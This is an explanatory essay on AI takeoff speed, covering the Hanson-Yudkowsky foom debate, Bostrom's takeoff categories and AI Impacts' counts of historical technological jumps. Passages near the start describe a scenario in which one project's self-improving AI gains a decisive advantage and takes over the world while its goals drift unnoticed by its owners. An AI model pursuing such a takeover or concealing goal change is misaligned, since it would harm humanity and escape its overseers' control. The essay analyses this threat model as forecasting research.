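# How often technological advances have been sudden, broad and concentrated, and what that implies for AI takeoff

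## What is claimed about the history of technology, and why does it matter for AI?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or how many firms and countries would share in it. Some researchers expect a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one project, starting small, quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. Others expect many organisations to improve their systems at the same time, perhaps very fast, with none of them far ahead for long. The disagreement is partly about computer science and partly about how often earlier technologies arrived suddenly, improved many abilities together and stayed under one project's control.

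Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the historical record makes foom very unlikely. His essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 14 April 2023) responded to a Future of Life Institute petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research, which ten thousand people had signed, and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson argued that most innovation, in human history and in biology, has been incremental. Progress sped up during the industrial revolution and again with computers, but he thinks it only rarely became "lumpy", meaning that a few large innovations supplied most of the gain.

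Hanson made the claim more specific in a later passage, which Arjun Panickssery (2023) excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that broadly improve abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Foom requires an advance with all three properties, which must be rarer still. He put the probability of the feared scenario at "much less than one percent", but this is not an estimate of how often the three properties have occurred together. In that scenario, the AI also turns from a tool into an agent with goals of its own, those goals change radically as it grows, and its owners fail to notice.

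Whether Hanson is right affects which safeguards would work. If many rival suppliers build capable AIs, he expects law, competition and liability to be the main checks on them, because suppliers and their customers bear the losses from most mistakes and so have reason to test. The worst failures would then resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually leave the rest of the world intact. Those checks would do little against a single system stronger than everyone else combined.

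### The scenario

The idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at intellectual activities could therefore design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls this loop recursive self-improvement and applies the term even to stages at which humans still do almost all of the work.

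Good's loop could in principle run across a whole economy, but foom puts it inside one small project. Hanson described the steps in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In his scenario, a small team has an AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's overall design and keeps it secret. With the improved system, it soon finds several related innovations. Together these make the system better than the entire rest of the world at innovation, theft, or some mixture of the two, and its resources grow until it takes over. All this happens within "days to months". Hanson thinks the scenario sounds like a comic-book plot, so his account may be unsympathetic.

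Yudkowsky's own version is similar. He and Hanson debated the matter on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in posts now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a local increase in capability at some point in AI's development, taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and would quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Three weeks earlier Hanson had summarised him as believing that a single computer could go in "a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

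The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014) and considered a wider range of speeds. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. In his account, a system reaches the human baseline when it matches a representative adult with ordinary tools and information, the crossover when its own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and the civilisation baseline when it equals all of humanity combined. Bostrom argued that the leading project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage somewhere on this path, his term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

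These claims are still current. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the same scenario, with a small team, very little computing power and a rise lasting days, weeks or perhaps months, and says it was common a decade or two earlier.

### Why the rise might be steep

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting such speed is feedback. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Without reinvestment, the total return grows linearly, as *y = mt*. With reinvestment, *dy/dt = my*, and the investment grows exponentially, as *y = e^(mt)*. Human research has so far added to knowledge without changing the brains that do the research, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would also improve the researcher. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall quickly or to accelerate explosively. Steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly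 the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

The bond equation gives steady exponential growth for any positive *m*, so it does not establish that by itself. A small extension, *dy/dt = y^p*, comes closer to what he had in mind. Here *p* represents how strongly present ability, *y*, feeds into further gains. As ability rises, the percentage growth rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* is exactly 1, and rises if *p* is above 1. In the last case, *y* becomes infinite in a finite time in the model. The algebra cannot establish whether *p* is above or below 1 for real AI research.

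A steep growth curve also doesn't show who is growing. The whole world economy could speed up together. Yudkowsky drew this distinction when he remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

### Why it takes all three properties

If an advance is not sudden, rivals have time to react. They can copy the leader, hire its staff or raise their own spending, and governments can step in. How sudden the advance must be to prevent this depends on the lead time, the gap between the first holder of a capability and the second. A project with a one-month lead can complete a one-week takeoff before its rival catches up, but not a five-year one. Bostrom thought the first project might well be the only one that mattered, because he expected gaps like the years and decades between different nations' first nuclear weapons or rockets.

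Breadth matters because dominating the world takes many skills. A program that became a thousand times better only at chess could not do it. The project in the scenario has to do science, engineering, strategy and much else, or at least be so good at innovation that it can acquire the other skills. Yudkowsky thought breadth would come more or less automatically. He argued that human skill in any one field comes from many mental parts working together, so a machine that did biology research at a human level would already contain most of what it needed for other jobs. He compared a machine that could do biology research but not other jobs to a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers.

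Without concentration, the third property, the gain spreads. If the team sells its discovery, publishes it or lets it leak, everyone's systems improve and the team's advantage shrinks. Hanson writes about secrecy, but a project can also be the only one with a capability because nobody else can afford it or because a patent keeps others out. In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that gains would tend to stay within one project because the AI projects he knew of used incompatible designs, and a system can modify its own code far more easily than it can translate the change for a system with a different design. His conclusion depended on future projects being as incompatible as those of 2008, and Hanson thought the trend was toward compatibility. Both accepted that leaks and shared standards narrow the gap between competitors. Hanson believed that information leaked much more easily by the time of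 farming and industry than it did when life began, when one form of life apparently eliminated every other.

### How could one project out-innovate the world?

Hanson had approached this question in November 2008 through an imaginary company, UberTool. The company would find a set of tools useful for improving one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

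The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the project failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, in addition to the few big ones Engelbart had. Yudkowsky thought it failed because the team's output did little to make the team itself more capable. Both explanations fit this one failed project, so it isn't enough to show which is right.

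In 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world is already innovating as hard as it can. Better software does help people write better software, but this gives the project no edge if the effect is about as strong outside the project as inside. A team that hides its improvements stops others from building on them, but it also forgoes the revenue that would pay for further improvements.

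Hanson held this view because he saw "intelligence" as a label for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many good specialised parts, or modules. He thought a system able to innovate across a wide range would need better versions of perhaps thousands of modules, far more work than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could do. He compared this to industry, which was spread across thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and brandishing it in the town square while everyone bowed.

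This picture is persuasive only to the extent that intelligence resembles industry. A single method that improved most of the modules at once would provide what the blacksmith lacked. Hanson granted that architecture sometimes has wide effects, but said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He also allowed an exception for software copies of human brains, because an almost-working copy is not much use and the last step might therefore bring a large gain all at once. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have broadly similar brain anatomy to ours but have achieved far less. He took this as only a slight hint that a few final changes to a mind can have disproportionately large effects.

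### From past frequency to a first estimate

Hanson's case relies heavily on the history of other technologies because neither he nor his opponent could inspect the AI systems they were arguing about. His rule in the debate was to approach distant, unfamiliar things with ideas that had already worked on familiar ones.

The simplest way to do that is to start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. The set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian lists fifty important technologies and finds that two of them arrived as sudden jumps. The base rate is 4 percent, so someone who knew only that a new technology belonged on the list would start by giving it a 4 percent chance of arriving as a sudden jump. If the historian found no jumps at all, an estimate of zero would be too confident. One standard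 correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary technology that jumped and one that didn't, which gives 1 in 52, or about 2 percent.

The estimate starts at odds of 1 to 51, and particular facts about the new technology then change it. Evidence five times as likely to turn up when a technology is about to jump as when it is not would raise the odds to 5 to 51, or about 9 percent.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. AI might belong with software, weapons, inventions in general, or the great changes in the pace of economic growth, such as farming and industry. Hanson used the last of these classes in 2008, but he counted at most three such changes in human history, which is very few to average over. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who groups self-improving AI with farming has already assumed a theory of what the two have in common.

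How often all three properties occur together depends on whether they are correlated. If each occurred in 1 advance in 20, independently of the others, all three would coincide in 1 advance in 8,000. But they may be correlated. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Panickssery's post, suggested that the first two are, since an ability to self-improve would itself produce fast progress. If 1 advance in 20 were sudden, half of those were also broad, and half of the sudden, broad advances were each confined to one project, all three properties would coincide in 1 advance in 80.

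It also matters whether "rare" means rare per advance or rare per decade. If each advance has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being of a certain kind, the chance of at least one among five hundred independent advances is about 39 percent. Hanson's claim is about individual advances, so a forecast about AI also has to include the number of advances it covers.

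## How do you measure whether a technology jumped?

Counting how many technologies arrived as sudden jumps first requires a definition of a jump. Impressions are a poor guide, because people outside a field often miss the smaller advances that led up to a famous invention. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) instead measured how many years of ordinary progress arrived at once with each new record in a technology's history. It was meant to provide a starting point for judging whether AI will jump.

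### The calculation

In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts started with a technology that someone had suggested as a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removes the seeds from cotton. The researchers chose a metric it should have affected, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected the best known value at each date. For each new record, they worked out how fast the metric had been improving beforehand. They measured the jump as the number of years the new gain would have taken at that pace, minus the years that had actually passed.

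For a metric that rises in a straight line, the size of the jump in years is

*D = (y₂ − y₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁)*

Here *y₁* and *t₁* are the value and date of the previous record, *y₂* and *t₂* are those of the new one, and *r* is the past rate of progress per year. In the project's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the past rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the metric grows exponentially, the first term becomes *ln(y₂/y₁) / g*, where *g* is the yearly rise in the metric's logarithm.

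Because of the subtraction, if a field stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress in one day, its jump is zero, even though that day would look like a breakthrough to anyone living through it.

Estimating the past rate also involves some judgement. The researchers took the average rate between the first and last points of whatever period seemed to represent the current trend. They assumed the trend was linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed something else, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt.

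A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large, so the 95-year example just misses the higher category. A sparse or erratic record can produce a big number by accident, so Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also used her own judgement to decide whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend. The project called a jump robust if it did. She counted the Egyptian pyramid of Djoser as robust because it stood 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was about 13. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, was also a large jump according to the formula, but she did not count it as robust because the trend was unclear after a leap as big as Djoser's.

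### The Great Eastern

When the steamship SS Great Eastern was launched in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) measures how far ahead of the trend the ship was, using an old British formula that estimates cargo capacity in tons from length and width. The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they used the Royal Navy's largest battleships as a stand-in. This seems reasonable, because the world's largest ship in 1855, the RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

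In the project's data, the naval record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, which is exponential growth of about 0.43 percent a year. Three years later, the Great Eastern came to 22,990 tons, nearly six times the 1855 record. At 0.43 percent a year, that increase would take 419 years, so the jump is 416 years. The researchers got a similar answer, 407 years, when they used displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside. The other standard curve, a straight line through the same two warships, would make the Great Eastern nearly 1,800 years early by tonnage, more than four times the exponential estimate.

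Neither of them fits the warships especially well, because the growth rate itself was rising. The researchers found that a hyperbola fitted better:

*tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)*

The constants *c* and *d* come from the data. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the ships' tonnage would become infinite. The self-improvement model *dy/dt = y^p* with *p* above 1 also reaches infinity at a finite date.

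In 1855, then, the curve was only about 14 years from reaching infinite ship size. The Great Eastern launched three years later, in 1858, at a size the curve would not reach until nearly the end of those 14 years, which makes it a jump of 11 years (or 13 by displacement). An infinitely large ship launched in 1858 would also have been only 11 years early.

Depending on the curve, the same ship is therefore either a jump of four centuries or one that barely reaches the lower threshold. The hyperbola fits more than two centuries of warships without a single jump of over ten years, whereas the usual treatment finds eleven in tonnage alone. But it predicted arbitrarily large ships by 1869, and nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899. The hyperbola also cannot register a large jump as it approaches that 1869 limit, so it is a poor test for one. AI Impacts kept the ship on its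 list of large, robust jumps, which seems defensible as long as anyone citing the 400-year figure also names the curve behind it.

Nuño Sempere studied the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and noted that other ships took 41 years to exceed its length. Counting the years until others catch up doesn't require choosing a curve, but it can only be done in hindsight.

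### Metrics, prototypes and missing data

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of curve, because an invention can jump on one metric and not on others. AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics for cotton gins, including the cotton a machine can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount each worker cleans per day in practice, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injuries.

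The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took more than a week to cross. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts measured a jump of 2,085 years. But Grace points out that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable may have brought no progress for long messages.

That cable also failed after about a month, and there wasn't another working one until 1866. AI Impacts counted both as jumps. Counting only services that customers could rely on would leave just the second jump, eight years after the first. The choice between the earlier and later dates depends on whether the question is about what was possible or what the telegraph changed.

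Gaps in the data can also create jumps. When the researchers knew only that an improvement had come at some point between 2010 and 2015, they entered all of it in 2015, which can make gradual progress look sudden. Whitney's cotton gin was a jump of 10 to 25 years, but two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each registered as jumps of more than a thousand years, possibly because nobody has found records of the machines in between. Even with perfect records, the size of a jump can depend on when you measure. Pellets shot into space in 1957 gave a 35-year jump in the altitude of man-made objects, based on their altitude one day into the flight. They were still climbing, so measuring at a different time would have given a different figure.

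Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, gave up on performance data. They argued that missing data points could explain the dramatic leaps earlier writers had reported in fast-improving fields, and that nobody had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. They instead used citations between patents to look for breaks in knowledge. Their best measure picked out patents that combined separate lines of earlier work and whose ideas persisted in later patents.

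A patent can break with earlier ideas without making anything work much better, so this measure doesn't show whether performance jumped. Missing data can't explain every apparent jump. Ships carried messages across the Atlantic until the telegraph cable worked, and no unrecorded ship could have come close to the cable's speed for short messages.

### A jump or a faster pace?

Progress can also speed up permanently without any single record standing far above the trend. Land speed records had been rising by about 1.8 miles per hour each year, but shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle they began rising by about 164, or 91 times as fast. When AI Impacts treated the whole history as one straight line, it found no jump of even ten years, because the new records came so close together that none was far from the average pace since the first record. It found four jumps of between 12 and 25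 years when it split the history into several straight lines.

How many jumps a burst like this contains depends partly on when you stop comparing new records with the old trend. After one surprisingly high record, the project's researchers usually still measured the next one against the old trend, but after two in a row they accepted that a faster period had begun.

Book production after the invention of printing in the fifteenth century shows the same thing over a longer period. The researchers had data for Western Europe from 600 to 1800, at intervals of 50 or 100 years. They measured four jumps of more than a century, two of them after printing began. Grace did not consider any of them robust, because points a century apart on an uneven trend will sometimes land a hundred years ahead of the best guess. The growth rate changed more clearly, with production going from doubling every 104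 years to doubling every 43. Counting only jumps misses most of the resulting difference in output, which over two centuries would be about 25-fold growth instead of fourfold.

Competitors have less time to react to a jump than to faster progress, but the two often occur together. In a quick look at the project's 38 trends, Grace found 15 with a sharp change in the pace of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She warned that this result needed checking before anyone relied on it.

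### Why jumps are hard to register in a fast field

When jumps are measured in years of past progress, the improvement needed to count as one depends on how fast the field was already improving. At the growth rate of Royal Navy ships before 1858, a ship 53 percent bigger than the last one would represent a century of progress. In a field that doubles every year, a century of progress multiplies the metric by about 10^30, and a thousandfold improvement represents only ten years, which barely counts as a jump.

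Young fields also have little past data to extrapolate from. When AI Impacts examined AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress on labelling images in 2012, it had only two years of earlier contest data to compare the result with.

The higher bar makes some sense, because a thousandfold leap is less surprising in a field that already improves a thousandfold every decade than it would be in shipbuilding. But a more surprising jump doesn't necessarily give a bigger advantage. The Great Eastern was four centuries ahead by one measure and still lost money for years. Even a "moderate" ten-year jump, on the other hand, could be enough of a lead for a takeoff lasting months if rivals were slow to copy it.

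An alternative is to calculate what share of a metric's total progress came from a single step. Suppose a metric rises from 1 to 1,000, and one invention takes it from 10 to 100. That step accounts for 90 of the 999 units gained, or 9 percent of total progress. It also accounts for one of the three tenfold increases, or a third of logarithmic progress. The logarithmic share is usually more informative for metrics that grow exponentially, because the latest gains make up most of the absolute total. AI Impacts calculated both shares. Neither requires extrapolating a trend, but both depend on the start and end dates of the data, and any step's share shrinks as later progress accumulates.

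### Can someone always find a smooth curve afterwards?

With so many choices available, a determined person could make almost any technology look gradual. Yudkowsky raised this problem in a debate with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects much smoother progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that progress may look continuous only in retrospect, once you know which metric to graph. Even foom might count as continuous if each version of a self-improving AI were only slightly better than the one before, in which case the claim that technology progresses continuously would rule nothing out.

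Whether nuclear weapons jumped depends on the metric. AI Impacts found a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Someone who wanted the bomb to look continuous could plot only the second metric. It is also easy to invent a metric that jumps, so AI Impacts excluded measures far from anything people care about, such as its own example of the number of live fish in Times Square.

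People who expect continuity reply that their claim covers only metrics that many people are already working hard to improve. In those cases someone has probably found the easy gains, and each further gain tends to be small. A sudden leap in something that a large industry had been trying to increase for years would count against this claim. The Great Eastern would count for less. Navies had good reasons to want bigger ships, which were harder to sink and carried more guns, but the Great Eastern was built for a passenger company, which needed profitable ones. Grace's results partly fit the reply. Metrics that captured one feature of a product jumped more often than those closer to its main purpose, although only three of the project's metrics tried to capture overall value, and those were especially hard to measure.

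The reply doesn't settle the case of the bomb, because an air force cares about both weight and cost, and anyone choosing between those metrics now already knows which one jumped. AI Impacts likewise adopted its hyperbolic curve after seeing that it fitted the ship data. A forecast of continuous progress is a real test only if the forecaster names the metric and the expected curve in advance, and shows that people are already trying to improve that metric.

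## How often have technologies jumped?

AI Impacts found clear jumps of a century or more in about a third of the trends it examined. That share probably overstates how common such jumps are, because its researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. A survey of 50 technologies chosen without that aim suggests the share is closer to one in ten, but it relies on quick personal judgements.

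### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts collected candidates from its own staff, online searches and outside suggestions, for which it offered a bounty in 2015. By April 2020 it had studied 21 areas of technology, such as ship size and explosives, and 38 trends within them. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large. One event can break records in several trends at once, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events. (Earlier versions of the page have lower totals, such as 68 jumps.)

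Grace judged only 15 of the 63 events robust. Five of those were moderate: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), the pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Each of the other ten equalled more than a century of earlier progress.

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
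| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working transatlantic cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 (payloads) |
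| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy released per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Grace's list dates the missile to 1958, but its first successful test was in August 1957. She expected many small errors in the underlying data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

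An advance could make this list without giving anyone much power. The missile did matter, because it cut the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, shelled Paris from 75 miles away and fired 25 miles into the air, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ loses all electrical resistance at just over 90 kelvin, when the record a year earlier was around 30. This was a striking result in physics, but the material still had to be cooled to about 180 degrees Celsius below zero.

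Four of the ten events are faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic, so the ten do not come from unrelated fields. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found happened after 1800, perhaps because the records are better, but there is no obvious sign that they have become more frequent since then. Including the moderate ones, nine robust events happened after 1900, seven of them by 1960.

### What the rates mean

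Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump in the period AI Impacts examined. Some of the twelve overlap heavily. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, because the researchers tracked the tallest structures in several slightly different ways, and the ship Great Eastern accounts for two. Counting areas of technology instead of trends avoids this overlap and gives nine out of 21, or 43 percent. The percentage is higher because an area with several trends has more chances to contain a jump.

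These percentages cover long stretches of history, so they don't show how likely a jump is in any particular year. AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years. Among trends that had at least one, the average is 0.002.

The researchers got the 0.001 by dividing the number of jumps in each trend by the trend's length in years and averaging the results, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. They also divided the total number of jumps by the total number of years, which gave a rate of around 0.0002 a year, or one jump every 5,000 years.

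An invented example shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and another covers 5,000, and each has a single jump. Their rates are 1 percent and 0.02 percent a year, which average 0.51 percent. Pooling them gives two jumps in 5,100 years, or 0.04 percent a year.

Neither method is ideal for a modern technology. The pooled rate depends heavily on how many thousands of years of poor ancient data the researchers include. In the data on structures, for example, the record took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen. Averaging the separate rates reduces this problem, but a single jump in a short trend can change the result a lot.

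Hanson claims that very lumpy advances are rare among advances in general. The closest figure is the share of new data points that were large, robust jumps, which averaged 1.4 percent, or 4.9 percent in trends that had at least one such jump. Most innovations never set a record, so they don't appear in these trends. Including them would make the share even smaller.

Rare jumps can still account for a lot of progress. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. In trends with at least one such jump, the average was 38 percent. Most of the progress still came from ordinary improvement and from smaller or less certain jumps, even though these were technologies that people suspected had jumped.

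All of these rates depend on the mix of metrics. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Those six contained two jumps, neither large. If broad AI ability is more like the cotton measure than the ship measure, 32 percent is probably too high a starting point for it.

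### How much does the selection matter?

AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and described the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It therefore called its rates a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it. It also never fully investigated about fifty other suggestions, which its *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists. Some of these might well have counted. According to one US Geological Survey report, aluminium fell from $8 a pound to $0.58 between 1887 and 1895, after chemists found a cheaper way to refine it. At the pace of the previous fifteen years, when the price fell by only $1, that drop would have taken 111 years. But other sources give different prices, some by orders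 of magnitude, so AI Impacts didn't reach a conclusion. It thought genome sequencing had probably made at least a moderate jump, but hadn't finished that case either.

Grace came to think that jumps, especially large ones, were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that there weren't many. But the project later received better suggestions and found many jumps where nobody was particularly looking for them, so she concluded that the earlier searches had been ineffective. The project's more systematic methods also found many jumps that look unremarkable on a graph, and she was less sure how much those mattered.

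AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), last updated in December 2020, still lists the same ten events and 53 smaller or less robust ones. Sempere separately checked ship size and the time needed to travel around the world, but nobody seems to have published a replication of the whole investigation.

### Famous advances that did not clearly jump

Penicillin is the most surprising of the cases where AI Impacts found no jump. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. The death rate never got ten years ahead of its trend between 1916 and 2015.

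Grace found that penicillin didn't appear to treat syphilis much more effectively than the previous drug, as long as patients took the older drug. Penicillin's main advantage was being far less unpleasant. The previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", was itself a big improvement on earlier treatments such as mercury. In the years before penicillin, doctors also treated some patients by deliberately infecting them with malaria. Grace's reading of the evidence was tentative and covered only syphilis, so penicillin may have brought a jump in treating some other infection.

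Whitney's cotton gin probably made only a moderate jump, and the data were too poor for Grace to call the jump robust. American cotton production was growing as quickly before the gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

Whether telecommunications jumped depends on the metric. The two transatlantic telegraph cables were enormous jumps for short messages. But AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015 in bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much information a system can carry and how far. The total capacity of transatlantic cables also grew smoothly from 1956 on. Particle accelerators showed no jump in the energy of the particles, the energy available in a collision, or a related measure of how close the particles get to the speed of light.

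The Haber process, which made large-scale production of ammonia for fertiliser practical, may be a similar case. It used about 60 percent less energy than a method from eight years earlier, but that method had cut energy use by at least 50 percent in two years. AI Impacts originally suggested that Haber's improvement was of ordinary size and happened to be the one that made the process affordable. It later withdrew this assessment because of a complication with the data.

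A technology can therefore transform an industry without jumping on the obvious metric. Grace's impression was that fame and jumps were only loosely connected, and that nuclear weapons were the clear example of both. If she is right, choosing famous technologies would inflate the rate of jumps less than one might expect. But the researchers also chose metrics on which they expected to see a jump, and that could inflate the rate a lot.

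### A sample chosen without looking for jumps

Estimating how common jumps are in general requires a list of technologies that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. They range from aviation and radar to condoms and roller coasters. For most, he read the Wikipedia article and judged whether there had plausibly been a jump and how big it was.

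He answered yes for 19 technologies, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies in the sample. They were in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

These judgements are less strict than AI Impacts' measurements, so he tried to adjust for the difference. About a third of the trends AI Impacts investigated had a large, robust jump, and he supposed that the same share of his 12 would qualify if someone examined them properly. That makes 4 out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to about 10 percent. He also suspected that the robustness requirement was too strict because it excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in European book prices after the invention of printing.

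A researcher from AI Impacts thought the conversion was reasonable. Sempere had roughly estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates, and AI Impacts had measured how many strong candidates hold up. AI Impacts had also investigated seven of Sempere's big jumps and confirmed three of them, all large and robust. Using that share, 43 percent, instead of a third would give about five technologies out of the 50, but seven cases are too few to favour either share.

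The same researcher was more worried about the categories. "Robotics" covers a huge number of separate technologies, and a category that wide will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare. The rate for individual technologies would then be much lower than the survey suggests. In response, Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, divided the 50 into 21 broad fields and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24 percent, but medium ones were more common in the broad fields (29 percent against 10). This is some evidence against the objection, but he tested it with the same quick judgements.

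Those judgements are the weakest part of the survey. The 50 technologies include the perpetual motion machine, which has never worked and so could not have jumped. In his notes, Sempere admits that he knew little about chromatography, bladed weapons or automation, and was particularly unsure about oscilloscopes. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him too ready to see them.

Some of his big jumps wouldn't count by AI Impacts' definition. He counted radar because it developed very quickly during the Second World War, but that could have been faster progress rather than a jump. He counted petroleum because the industry began growing rapidly around 1850. One critic pointed out that the use of a product often rises sharply when it replaces a worse one, even if the service it provides, such as heating or transport, improves gradually.

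His choice for transistors was the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. Critics replied that it was initially slower and less reliable than existing transistors and that its advantages took decades to appear. The number of computations a dollar could buy grew at nearly the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. He may also have missed jumps. He rated cryptography as only a medium case, based on an unbreakable cipher called the one-time pad. Another reader thought he should have considered the 1976 discovery of a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key while someone listens in.

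A commenter objected more generally that this counting doesn't measure what matters for risk, which is whether people have time to react. Small improvements in ships may have looked gradual to their builders, but the commenter asked how they looked to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that wartime radar had been sudden for the German navy, whose submarines became much less effective once it was in use.

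### From 24 percent to a rate per year

Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. The 12 with big jumps had existed for an average of 1,055 years before their first big jump, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 percent a year. But this average includes the ancient histories of technologies like printing and petroleum, and he found no big jumps between 1450 and 1850. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The remaining 11 took between 13 and 163 years to jump, with an average of 88, which gives his figure of about 1 percent a year.

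That 1 percent figure applies only to technologies that eventually jump. It leaves out the years in which other technologies didn't jump, and nobody knows in advance which technologies will. Sempere allowed for this by multiplying the 1 percent by his 10 percent chance of a large, robust jump, which gives 0.1 percent a year.

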